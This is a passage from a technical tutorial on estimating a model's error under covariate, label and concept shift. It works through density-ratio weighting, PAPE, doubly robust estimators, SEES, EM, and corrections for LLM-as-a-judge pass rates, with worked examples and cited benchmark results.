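$$R_T=\int p_T(x)\,\mathbb{E}_T[\ell\mid x]\,dx=\int p_T(x)\,\mathbb{E}_S[\ell\mid x]\,dx=\int p_S(x)\,w(x)\,\mathbb{E}_S[\ell\mid x]\,dx=\mathbb{E}_S[w(x)\,\ell].$$

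The second step assumes covariate shift, which means that the expected loss at each input is the same in both data sets. The third step multiplies and divides by $p_S(x)$, so every input that occurs in the target data must also be possible in the source data. With $n$ labelled cases, the estimate is the weighted average $\sum_i w_i\ell_i/\sum_i w_i$.

An analyst who weights by only part of the input must also assume that the error rate within each group stays the same. Weighting the camera's photographs by time of day works only if the error rate stays at 5% by day and 25% at night. If more of the night photographs in the target data were taken in rain, 25% is too low, even though the model handles any particular photograph exactly as before.

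### Getting the weights from a classifier

Time of day has two values, so counting gives the weights. A patient's record has dozens of fields and may match no other record exactly. The usual solution is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Pool $n_S$ source inputs and $n_T$ target inputs, and let $h(x)$ be the classifier's probability that input $x$ came from the target data. If that probability is accurate, its odds reflect how many inputs like $x$ each side contributed:

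$$\frac{h(x)}{1-h(x)}=\frac{n_T\,p_T(x)}{n_S\,p_S(x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x)=\frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{h(x)}{1-h(x)}.$$

The pool contains 1,000 source and 2,000 target photographs, including 800 daytime photographs from each set. A daytime photograph therefore has $h=0.5$ and odds of 1, which gives it a weight of $\tfrac{1000}{2000}\times 1=0.5$. The night photographs include 200 source and 1,200 target, so their odds are 6 and their weight is 3. Calculating these weights doesn't require the correct answers.

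The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, especially near 1. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, $h=0.98$ gives a weight of 49 and $h=0.99$ gives 99, so an error of one percentage point can roughly double the weight.

### What weighting costs in precision

Weighting makes the estimate less precise because a few cases carry much of the total. The effective sample size expresses the loss as a number of equally weighted cases:

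$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, comes from the variance of a weighted average. If every loss has variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2/(\sum_i w_i)^2$, which equals $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. For 1,000 labelled photographs, 800 by day and 200 at night, the weights add up to $400+600=1{,}000$ and their squares to $200+1{,}800=2{,}000$. The effective sample size is therefore $1{,}000^2/2{,}000=500$.

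The standard error of the 17% estimate is then about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the original 9%. The formula slightly understates the standard error because night-time losses vary more than daytime ones and carry more weight. A direct calculation gives 1.9 points, about the same as with 400 randomly chosen, labelled target photographs.

### Using the weights to recalibrate confidence

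Density-ratio weights can also correct confidence that a covariate shift has made unreliable. In the earlier example, the model was 80% confident for every patient, but its accuracy was 90% for young patients and 70% for old ones. The share of old patients then rose from half to nine-tenths, so old patients get a weight of $0.9/0.5=1.8$ and young ones $0.1/0.5=0.2$. The weighted share of right answers is $0.5\times 0.2\times 90+0.5\times 1.8\times 70=72\%$, which is the true target accuracy, so a confidence of 80% should be corrected to 72%.

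Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, turn this correction into a general method called Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE). They first train a classifier to distinguish source from target inputs and use it to compute the weights. They then fit a regression on the weighted source cases that predicts the correct answer from the model's score. Finally, they apply the regression to the target scores and add up the resulting probabilities, as in the expected confusion matrix. The regression leaves the model's own predictions unchanged. If the recalibrated scores have an average calibration error of $\alpha$ on the target data, the estimate of accuracy is off by at most $\alpha$, apart from sampling error, but there is no such guarantee for F1.

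Plain weighting and PAPE need the same weights, but plain weighting is more sensitive to a single unusual case. Each loss in plain weighting is 0 or 1, so one misread plate with a weight of 50 can shift the estimate noticeably. PAPE averages smoother probabilities over all the target cases, although a case with a large weight can still distort its regression.

Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on five prediction tasks, such as whether a person is employed, using US census data from 50 states. For each state and task, they trained five kinds of model on 2015 data, fitted the estimators on 2016 data, and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. They dropped small data sets and models that did worse than chance, which left 959 combinations of model and data set, with 36,557 batches.

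The table gives the mean absolute estimation error in units of the metric's standard error, measured on random samples of 2,000 people from 2016. For a model with 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. Reverse testing trains a second model to imitate the first one's target predictions and scores it on the labelled source data. Optimal transport measures how far the target scores would have to move to match the source labels.

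| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change since 2016 | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Reverse testing | 2.31 | 1.85 | 2.06 |
| Optimal transport | 2.10 | – | – |
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| Calibrated confidence without weights | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Plain density-ratio weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
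| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

An average error of about 0.8 standard errors is unavoidable, because a model's accuracy on 2,000 people varies by chance even if its expected accuracy is known exactly. This chance variation can be removed from the root-mean-square errors, since independent errors add in squares and chance contributes about 1. For accuracy, the root-mean-square errors were 1.28 for PAPE, 1.40 for plain weighting, 1.75 for unweighted confidence and 2.88 for assuming no change. Removing chance leaves roughly 0.8, 1.0, 1.4 and 2.7 standard errors. For a model with 80% accuracy, PAPE would typically be off by 0.7 percentage points and plain weighting by 0.9, so plain weighting achieves most of PAPE's improvement over assuming no change without the recalibration step.

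Three of the four authors work at NannyML, which makes monitoring software, and were testing their own method. The test was also fairly easy, because each model was evaluated in the state where it was trained, on data only one or two years newer than the reference data. When a model's performance changed by less than two standard errors, the assumption that it had not changed was accurate enough.

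### When only some source cases have labels

Many organisations face the selective labels problem, meaning that they record an answer only for cases that someone selected. A hospital learns a patient's troponin level only if a doctor orders the test, and a bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it lent them the money. Ulichney and Coston (2026) study this problem together with covariate shift in *Beyond the Training Distribution*.

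Let $D=1$ if a source case has a label, and let $\pi(x)$ be the chance of that for input $x$. The method assumes that, among cases with the same recorded inputs, having a label is unrelated to the answer. A labelled case can then stand in for similar unlabelled ones, and the identity becomes

$$R_T=\mathbb{E}_S\left[w(x)\,\frac{D}{\pi(x)}\,\ell\right].$$

Suppose someone labelled half of the camera's 800 daytime photographs and a quarter of its 200 night photographs. The 400 labelled daytime photographs get a weight of $0.5/0.5=1$ and the 50 labelled night photographs get $3/0.25=12$. The estimate is again 17%. With only the original weights of 0.5 and 3, it would be 13.6%. But correcting for selection makes the estimate less precise, because the 450 labelled photographs then have an effective sample size of only 132.

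Ulichney and Coston reduce the dependence on such weights with a doubly robust estimator. They train another model, $\hat\mu(x)$, to predict the loss from the input, average its predictions over the target data, and use the labelled source cases to correct its mistakes:

$$\hat R_T=\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j\in T}\hat\mu(x_j)+\frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i\in S,\,D_i=1}\frac{\hat w(x_i)}{\hat\pi(x_i)}\left[\ell_i-\hat\mu(x_i)\right].$$

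Suppose $\hat\mu$ correctly predicts a 5% error by day but predicts 15% at night, when the true error is 25%. The first term is $0.4\times 5+0.6\times 15=11\%$. The 50 labelled night photographs have an average loss 10 points above the prediction, and their total weight is 600 out of 1,000, so the second term adds 6 points and the estimate is 17%. If $\hat\mu$ is right and the weights are wrong, the second term averages to zero and the estimate is also 17%. If both are wrong, the estimate's error depends on the product of the two errors. For example, a night weight that is 10% too low would reduce the correction from 6 points to 5.4, leaving the estimate only 0.6 points off.

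Ulichney and Coston tried this on US intensive care records, training a model at one hospital and estimating its error at three others whose patients differed in age, race or ethnicity. They used real patient records but simulated the outcomes and the choice of who got a label, so they knew the true error. The doubly robust estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. An estimator that corrected only for covariate shift overestimated the error, and its bias grew as labelling depended more strongly on patients' characteristics. The doubly robust estimator's advantage in total error was less clear. The covariate-shift estimator did about as well at one hospital, and the estimator that corrected only for selective labels did about as well at another. At the third, the uncertainty was too large to rank the estimators.

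The next experiment used real laboratory results, such as troponin and a blood marker of heart failure. For the heart failure marker, the doubly robust estimate of the error was much higher at two hospitals than the uncorrected source error. However, nobody knows the results of tests that doctors didn't order, so this experiment can't show which estimate was closer to the truth. The key assumption is also doubtful here, because doctors often order a troponin test when a patient reports chest pain or looks unwell, whereas the prediction model's inputs were demographics, admission details and the type of intensive care unit. In a separate simulation where a hidden variable affected both the labelling and the outcome, every estimator became more biased as that variable's influence grew.

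### Missing inputs and extreme weights

Weighting can't estimate the error on inputs that never occur in the source data. If 10% of the target photographs show plates covered in snow and no source photograph does, there is nothing to give more weight to. The average source weight offers a warning, because its expected value is the share of the target data that the source data cover. In this case it should be about 0.9 instead of 1. Analysts often rescale weights to average exactly 1, which removes the warning. (Without labels, an analyst can still give a range for the total error by allowing any error rate on the snowy plates.)

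Rare inputs cause a milder version of the problem. If 1% of the source photographs were taken at night but 60% of the target photographs were, each night photograph in the source gets a weight of 60. In a sample of 1,000 labelled photographs, the ten taken at night then carry 60% of the total weight, and the effective sample size falls to about 28.

Extreme weights are also likely when there are many inputs. Suppose ten independent yes-or-no inputs each shift from 80/20 to 40/60, as time of day did. Each shift halves the effective sample size, so all ten together divide it by $2^{10}=1{,}024$, and 1,000 labelled cases have an effective sample size of about one. The effective sample size computed from the actual weights may look much larger, because the sample probably lacks the rare cases with the largest weights. Białek and colleagues therefore recommend PAPE mainly for data with few inputs.

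An analyst can reduce the problem by matching fewer things. The weights don't have to make the source data resemble the target data in every respect, only in those that affect the model's error. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, choose a list of statistics $\Phi(x)$ and look for the weights closest to equal that make the source averages of those statistics match the target averages. The solution always has the form

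$$\lambda_i=\frac{e^{\xi\cdot\Phi(x_i)}}{\sum_k e^{\xi\cdot\Phi(x_k)}},$$

where the numbers $\xi$ are set so that the averages match. If the only statistic is the share of night photographs, this method reproduces the weights 0.5 and 3, up to a common scale. For general use, they sort each input and the model's own score into ten bins and match the share of cases in each bin.

Matching only the mean can miss a shift. If half the source cases are at $-1$ and half at $+1$, while half the target cases are at $-2$ and half at $+2$, both means are 0, so matching them would leave the weights unchanged even though none of the values overlap. Amoukou and colleagues compared their method with classifier weights and with a method that matches only means, on 292 artificial shifts. To create each shift, they split data on income, credit or health into two parts by a single input, such as age above or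 below the median. The source data were one part plus a tenth of the other, and the target data were the remaining nine-tenths. If the two parts are the same size, only 1 in 11 source cases comes from the same part as the target data, so perfect weights would be 11 for those cases and 0 for the rest.

Under the most harmful of these shifts, the model's error (the average gap between the predicted probability and the true answer) rose by 11 to 21 points. The new method's estimates were off by 0.9 points, compared with 2.6 for classifier weights and 11.1 for matching means. The new method's inventors again ran the test themselves, but classifier weights also did fairly well.

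### When the answers shift along with a few inputs

For cases like the customers in the first section, who left more often in some states and less often in others, Chen and colleagues propose an assumption called sparse joint shift. The answer $y$ and a few inputs $x_I$, such as the state, can change together in any way, but given those, the remaining inputs keep their distribution:

$$p_S(x_{\text{rest}}\mid x_I,y)=p_T(x_{\text{rest}}\mid x_I,y).$$

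With no inputs in $x_I$, this is label shift. The weight now depends on the answer as well as on the inputs, which seems to require target labels. Chen and colleagues' method, called SEES, avoids this by looking for weights that reproduce the inputs in the target data:

$$p_T(x)=\sum_y w(x_I,y)\,p_S(x,y).$$

One example uses records of COVID-19 tests. In the source data, 40% of both young and old people test positive. In the target data, these rates are raised to 50% for young people and 80% for old people. The correct weights for old people are therefore $0.8/0.4=2$ for positive cases and $0.2/0.6=0.33$ for negative ones.

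An analyst can estimate these weights from unlabelled data by repeating the first section's label shift calculation, which used the frequency of fever to find the infection rate, separately for young and old people. This works only if, within each age group, infected and uninfected people differ in how often they have the symptom. Chen and colleagues' general condition is a stricter version of this requirement, and it rules out shifts in which more than half of the inputs change along with the answer.

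In the COVID-19 example, the model's accuracy changed by 15.5 points. SEES estimated 16.7, a method for label shift estimated 26.3, and a density-ratio method for covariate shift estimated 1.6. The density-ratio estimate was poor because the numbers of young and old people hardly changed, but the relationship between old age and the correct label did.

Chen and colleagues simulated that shift so that it fit their assumption. They also tested the methods on real differences between states and years in US census data. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the versions of SEES designed for continuous and for discrete inputs.

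| Task and shift | Covariate-shift method | Label-shift method | SEES, continuous | SEES, discrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, between states | 5.2 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Income, between states | 3.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Insurance, between years | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

SEES is clearly better on the first two tasks. On the third, its discrete version is slightly worse than the much simpler label-shift method. SEES is also slightly worse than that method under pure label shift, and its error tends to grow with the number of inputs that shift.

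Amoukou and colleagues got much less favourable results for SEES. They combined their artificial splits with a change in the share of positive answers, from 20% in the source data to 50% in the target data. Where the model's error rose by 27 to 34 points, SEES was off by 22 to 24 points and ordinary classifier weights by 25, so both missed most of the change. Their own method was off by 6 points. It's unclear why it did so much better than classifier weights, since both sets of weights depend only on the inputs. Until someone independent repeats the comparison, it seems safer to use SEES as a check on another estimate, when a user has a specific reason to think that only one or two inputs shifted along with the answers.

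### How often the answer changes given the input

Ordinary weighting does not correct for concept shift at all. In world B of the sepsis clinic example, giving last year's few clinic patients more weight leaves the estimate at 10%, while the true error is 26%. When Ulichney and Coston simulated a growing change in $p(y\mid x)$, the bias of all their estimators, including the doubly robust one, grew with it.

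With labels on both sides, an analyst can measure how much of a past change in error this accounts for. Let $R_w$ be the weighted source error. Then

$$R_T-R_S=(R_w-R_S)+(R_T-R_w).$$

The increase in error has two parts, one due to the changed mix of inputs and one that the mix doesn't explain. If the camera's error was 9% on the source data, 17% after weighting and 20% when someone checked the target photographs, the changed mix explains 8 of the 11 percentage points. The other 3 come from concept shift, poorly estimated weights or chance.

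This second part is the error we see when we check a covariate-shift estimate against real labels. For Chen and colleagues' census tasks it was typically 3.4 to 5.2 points. The covariate-shift method also never beat the label-shift method on those tasks, which would be surprising if $p(y\mid x)$ had stayed the same and the weights were accurate. Białek and colleagues found a much smaller unexplained part when models stayed in the same state for a year or two, about 0.9 points for a model with 80% accuracy. These results suggest that concept shift matters more when a model is used in a new place than when it stays in the same one, though the insurance task, with an error of 5 points between years, doesn't fit this pattern.

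Estimates are less accurate when the shift is larger. Amoukou and colleagues also used the census data to test models trained on one combination of state and year on another. Where the model's error rose by 24 to 34 points, estimates using classifier weights were off by 16.7 points on average. Estimates using their own weights, which also depend only on the inputs, were off by just 5.5 points, so concept shift may not explain all of the error in the classifier-based estimates. The changed mix of inputs could explain most of the rise, and the classifier could have estimated the weights badly. The better result could also be a coincidence, because their method also did well on the artificial shifts where $p(y\mid x)$ had changed by design.

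These figures measure the size of the unexplained error, not how often concept shift occurs. They also come from surveys of a single country, with tasks such as predicting income and employment, so they may not apply to hospitals or fraud detection. An organisation with labelled data from two periods can get a more relevant figure by estimating the model's error on the later period without using that period's labels, then comparing the estimate with the error measured using those labels.

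## Correcting a measured rate with known error rates

Density-ratio weights are unreliable under label shift, but a classifier's or judge's error rate on each class stays the same. An analyst who knows those error rates can correct its counts.

Suppose an LLM judge passes 60% of a chatbot's answers to new questions, and nobody has graded those answers by hand. People have graded an older reference set, where the judge passed 90% of the right answers (a sensitivity of 0.9) and rejected 70% of the wrong ones (a specificity of 0.7).

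### From the pass rate to the true rate

Let $\theta$ be the share of new answers that are right, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. The judge passes right answers at the rate $q_1$ and wrong ones at the rate $1-q_0$, so its overall pass rate is

$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Here $0.6=0.9\theta+0.3(1-\theta)$, which gives $\theta=50\%$. Out of 1,000 answers, 500 are right and 450 of those pass, while 150 of the 500 wrong ones pass too. Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

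$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}=\frac{0.6+0.7-1}{0.7+0.9-1}=\frac{0.3}{0.6}=0.5.$$

The denominator, $J$, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The fever example in the first section used the same calculation, with $J=0.4$, to get an infection rate of 80% from a fever rate of 52%.

This judge's pass rate is $0.3+0.6\theta$, which equals the true rate only when the true rate is 75%. The pass rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. It also understates improvement. If the chatbot's true rate rises from 50% to 60%, the pass rate rises only from 60% to 66%, because $J$ multiplies every difference in the true rate.

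The raw count is usually wrong even without any shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the correction addresses the classifier's own bias, which exists whether or not the class frequencies have changed. Label shift matters because it guarantees that error rates measured on source data still hold on target data.

The correction can give impossible results. If the judge passed only 25% of the new answers, the formula would return $-8\%$. Programs usually replace this with zero, but that hides a useful warning. A judge with a specificity of 0.7 should pass about 30% of the answers even if every one is wrong, so a pass rate well below that in a large sample means the old error rates no longer apply.

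### How precise the corrected rate is

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a judge with these error rates as their main example. If the judge grades $n$ new answers and the reference set contains $m_1$ right and $m_0$ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

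The three terms come from the sampling errors in the pass rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. With 1,000 new answers and 100 reference answers of each kind, they add up to $0.00024+0.000525+0.000225=0.00099$. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.00099}/0.6$, or 5.2 percentage points. About three-quarters of the variance comes from the reference set, so having the judge grade a million more answers would reduce the standard error only to 4.6 points.

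To calculate the 95% interval, Lee and colleagues add one pass and one rejection to each half of the reference set and about two of each to the new verdicts. They also shift the interval's centre slightly. Both adjustments make the interval more reliable in small samples. In the example, it runs from 39.4% to 60.3%. They tested the method in simulations with the same judge and sample sizes, at 21 true rates from 0% to 100%. At every one, the interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The ordinary interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates, presumably those near 75%.

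Dividing by $J$ magnifies any mistake in the inputs. If the specificity is really 0.70 but the reference set gives 0.67, the corrected rate is 47.4% instead of 50%. A much weaker judge, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, has $J=0.1$ and passes 55% of answers when half are right. A specificity estimate 3 points too low then gives a corrected rate of $0.02/0.07=28.6\%$, and one 3 points too high gives 61.5%. With the same sample sizes, the standard error is 38 points, so the interval covers nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%.

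In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the language model Mistral Large graded another model's answers to biology questions with an estimated $J$ of 0.09 (95% interval $-0.06$ to 0.25), so its verdicts may have carried no information. The paper recommends reporting $J$ before relying on any corrected rate.

Researchers disagree about whether a classifier used only for counting needs to be accurate. *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift* (2021) describes both views and mentions a simulation in which a more accurate classifier gave much shorter intervals. The variance formula suggests that a poor classifier can give the right count with enough cases, but halving $J$ roughly quadruples the number needed.

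The correction can also make an estimate worse. If 70% of the answers are right, the judge in the example passes 72%, which is only 2 points too high. The corrected rate has a standard error of 4.8 points. Greiner showed in 2003 that the corrected rate can have a higher mean squared error than the raw one. An analyst can't know in advance whether the true rate is close to the point where the judge's mistakes cancel.

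When people can choose which answers go into the reference set, they can reduce the standard error without more work. If only 10% of the new answers are right, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because $(1-\theta)^2$ is 0.81 and $\theta^2$ is 0.01. Lee and colleagues' rule of thumb sets

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1}\approx\left(\frac1p-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}},$$

which here means about 151 wrong answers and 49 right ones. The standard error falls from 7.3 points with an even split to 6.2.

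### More than two classes

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends the correction to any number of classes. If the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so does the frequency of each prediction within that class, because a fixed model's prediction depends on the true class only through the input. This is true of any classifier, including an inaccurate or badly calibrated one.

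Suppose a classifier sorts chest X-rays into healthy lungs, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia. The source data give these error rates:

| Prediction | Truly healthy | Truly bacterial | Truly viral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Bacterial | 5% | 70% | 30% |
| Viral | 5% | 20% | 60% |

In the target data the classifier labels 50% of the X-rays healthy, 21.5% bacterial and 28.5% viral. Write $C$ for the table as a matrix, $\mu$ for these three shares and $\pi$ for the unknown true frequencies. Then

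$$\mu=C\pi,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=C^{-1}\mu.$$

The solution is 50% healthy, 10% bacterial and 40% viral. As a check, the second row gives $0.05\times 50+0.7\times 10+0.3\times 40=21.5\%$. This raw share of bacterial pneumonia is more than double the corrected share because the classifier mistakes so many viral cases for bacterial ones.

The method needs source cases from every class that occurs in the target data, and the columns of $C$ must differ enough for the equations to have a single solution. If two classes produce the same mix of predictions, you can't tell from the predictions how many cases belong to each. With two classes, the determinant of $C$ is $J$. With more classes, the smallest singular value of $C$ plays a similar role, and Lipton and colleagues' bound on the squared error grows with the inverse of its square.

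More classes also mean more error rates to estimate from the same labels. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that sorts 1,000 papers into six grades and favours the middle grades. On average over ten runs, the judge put 312 papers in "weak accept", where 250 belonged, and correcting with 200 reference papers reduced this to 265. But the corrected average had a standard error of 11.8 papers, compared with 2.4 for the raw average, so the corrected count in a single run would typically vary by about 37 papers. They suggest merging rare categories if there are too few labelled examples.

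### Using confidence instead of predicted classes

Matrix inversion treats a 51% prediction and a 99% prediction alike. Saerens and colleagues proposed a method in 2002 that uses the probabilities themselves. It finds the class frequencies that make the target data most likely, with an algorithm called expectation maximisation (EM). Let $s_i$ be the source frequency of class $i$, $p_i(x)$ the model's probability for that class, and $\pi_i$ the current guess of its target frequency, which starts at $s_i$. The algorithm repeats two steps:

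1. Adjust each case's probabilities to the current guess: $r_i(x)=\dfrac{(\pi_i/s_i)\,p_i(x)}{\sum_j(\pi_j/s_j)\,p_j(x)}$.
2. Average the adjusted probabilities over the target data to get the next guess: $\pi_i=\frac1n\sum_x r_i(x)$.

In the fever example, the probability of infection among source patients was 75% with a fever and 33% without one, and 52% of the target patients had a fever. EM starts from the source infection rate of 50%, and its first average is $0.52\times 75+0.48\times 33.3=55\%$. The next two rounds give 59% and 62%, and the guesses settle at 80%, the same answer as before. The two methods agree here because fever is the only input and has only two values. With finer probabilities, EM can get more information from the same cases.

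EM needs the model's probabilities to be calibrated on the source data. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found that ordinary temperature scaling often wasn't enough, because it left some classes with probabilities that were too high on average. They therefore add a separate constant $b_i$ for each class, so that the score becomes $z_i/T+b_i$ before the softmax. They also set $s_i$ to the model's average recalibrated probability for class $i$ on source data, instead of the observed class frequency, so that EM estimates no change in class frequencies when there is none. They prove that the likelihood is concave, so EM can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

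They tested the methods by resampling labelled images to create new class frequencies. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the median mean squared error) in the estimated class weights. A class's weight is its target frequency divided by its source frequency. CIFAR-100 contains photographs in 100 categories, and the retinopathy images show eyes with different degrees of diabetic damage. Regularised inversion is a later version of matrix inversion that limits extreme weights. Both inversion columns use probabilities recalibrated with class constants.

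| Test | EM, no recalibration | EM, temperature only | EM, class constants | Inversion | Regularised inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, extreme shift, 8,000 images | 0.089 | 0.083 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| CIFAR-100, extreme shift, 10,000 images | 1.31 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-100, mild shift, 10,000 images | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Retinopathy, healthy share cut from 73% to 50%, 500 images | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.93 |

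EM with class constants does well throughout, though it is not the best method in every row. EM without recalibration can be far worse than inversion, and more data may not fix this. Under the extreme CIFAR-10 shift, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 images cut the mean squared error of uncalibrated EM by only 24%, compared with 70% for inversion on the same uncalibrated probabilities.

All of these tests were designed to have label shift. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) had already pointed out that most if not all of the published results on the confusion-matrix method came from controlled tests of this kind, so the method may well do worse where there is little evidence of label shift. The same caution applies to EM.

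### From class frequencies to the model's error

When a judge grades answers, the corrected rate is already the accuracy that we want. When a classifier sorts X-rays, the corrected frequencies are only an intermediate step. Under label shift the classifier's error within each class stays the same, so its total error is

$$R_T=\sum_y p_T(y)\,\mathbb{E}_S[\ell\mid y].$$

The X-ray classifier is wrong on 10% of healthy lungs, 30% of bacterial cases and 40% of viral ones. If the source data were 80% healthy, 10% bacterial and 10% viral, its error rate on that data was $8+3+4=15\%$. With the new frequencies of 50%, 10% and 40%, its error rate is $0.5\times 10+0.1\times 30+0.4\times 40=24\%$.

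This is the same as reweighting the labelled source cases by their correct answers instead of their inputs. Healthy cases get a weight of $0.5/0.8=0.625$, bacterial ones 1 and viral ones 4. The same weights work for any other measure of error. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) use them in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* to estimate a classifier's calibration error on the target data. Their estimates were better with the true weights than with estimated ones. In one comparison of weight estimators on CIFAR-100, with unbalanced source classes and balanced target classes, regularised inversion did best, ahead of EM with class constants.

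The total error is often easier to estimate than the class frequencies. With two classes it equals $(1-q_0)+\theta(q_0-q_1)$, so a mistake in $\theta$ is multiplied by the difference between the model's accuracies on the two classes. In the fever example, where the specificity is 0.8 and the sensitivity is 0.6, an infection rate that is off by 10 points changes the estimated error by 2 points.

### Five estimators and what each one holds fixed

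Other ways of combining a judge's verdicts with a reference set look just as reasonable. The best known is the difference estimator, which prediction-powered inference uses. It takes the judge's pass rate on the target data and subtracts the judge's average excess on the reference set. Let $p_T$ and $p_R$ be the pass rates on target and reference data, and $\theta_R$ the true rate in the reference set. Then

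$$\hat\theta_{\text{diff}}=p_T+(\theta_R-p_R).$$

Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and half of the new answers are right. The judge then passes 60% of the new answers. The difference estimator subtracts the judge's bias on the reference answers from that figure, so its result depends on how many reference answers are right. If 75% are right, the judge passes $0.9\times 75+0.3\times 25=75\%$ of them, the measured bias is zero, and the estimator returns 60%. If only 25% are right, the judge passes 45%, which is 20 points too many, and the estimator returns 40%. Inverting the error rates returns the true rate of 50% in both cases.

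Lee and colleagues compare five estimators by which quantity each holds fixed between the reference set and the target data. The last two columns apply the estimators to the example. In the fourth row, $a$ is the share of right answers among the reference answers that the judge passed, and $b$ is the share among those it rejected.

| Estimator | Formula | Assumption | Reference 75% right | Reference 25% right |
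|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | $p_T$ | The pass rate equals the true rate | 60% | 60% |
| Reference set only | $\theta_R$ | The true rate is unchanged | 75% | 25% |
| Difference | $p_T+\theta_R-p_R$ | The judge's average excess is unchanged | 60% | 40% |
| Conditional | $p_T\,a+(1-p_T)\,b$ | The chance of being right, given the verdict, is unchanged | 66% | 32% |
| Inverted error rates | $(p_T+q_0-1)/J$ | The chance of each verdict, given the truth, is unchanged | 50% | 50% |

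The difference estimator can be written as $\theta_R+J(\theta_T-\theta_R)$, which is the reference set's true rate plus a fraction $J$ of the gap between that rate and the target's. With $J=0.6$ and a gap of 25 points, the estimate misses the target's true rate by 10 points. With a near-perfect judge, there would be hardly any error.

Lee and colleagues simulated this situation 10,000 times for each of a range of reference sets, in which 25% to 75% of the answers were right. Only the inverted estimator was unbiased for every set. The simulation kept the judge's error rates fixed, so it confirms the algebra but can't show how real judges behave. The true rate could plausibly change like this in practice, since people often collect a reference set in advance to study the judge's mistakes and then keep using it. The judge's error rates are less certain to stay the same, because they can differ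 between the systems it grades.

Their test on real data used Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, they estimated how often people preferred each of six models from 2023. They repeated the test 100 times, each time using a random 10% of the human votes as the reference set. The raw rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of the repetitions, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Because the splits were random, the reference and target data had the same true rate apart from chance, so the test provides little evidence about how the correction performs under a shift.

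They also checked how often each method ranked all six models correctly:

| Judge | Raw rates | Corrected rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of the votes as reference set | 61% | 75% |

If a judge had the same positive $J$ and the same specificity for every model, its raw rates would rank the models correctly, apart from chance errors. The raw rates from Gemini 3 Flash as a judge never ranked the models correctly, so its error rates probably differ between models. GPT-4.1's raw ranking was mostly right, and correcting it with a small reference set added more error from noise than it removed from bias. With four times as many reference votes, the correction helped.

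### When the difference estimator is better

If someone draws the reference set at random from the target data, the true rate is the same in both apart from chance. The difference estimator is then unbiased for any judge, however poor. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its variance. If the judge grades a share $d$ of the answers wrongly and the reference set contains $m$ answers, it is

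$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{diff}})=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{d-(p-\theta)^2}{m}.$$

No term in this variance is divided by $J$. They prove that in large samples the variance is lower than the inverted estimator's unless the judge is perfect.

A tuned version does better still. It multiplies the judge's contribution by a number $\lambda$, chosen to minimise the variance:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\theta_R+\lambda(p_T-p_R).$$

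Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the plain difference estimator, and $\lambda=0$ uses only the human labels. With 1,000 new answers, 200 reference answers and a true rate of 50%, the best $\lambda$ is 0.52. The standard error is 2.9 percentage points for the tuned estimator, 3.4 for the plain one and 5.2 for inversion. Averaging the 200 human labels gives a standard error of 3.5 points, so inversion is less precise here than not using the judge.

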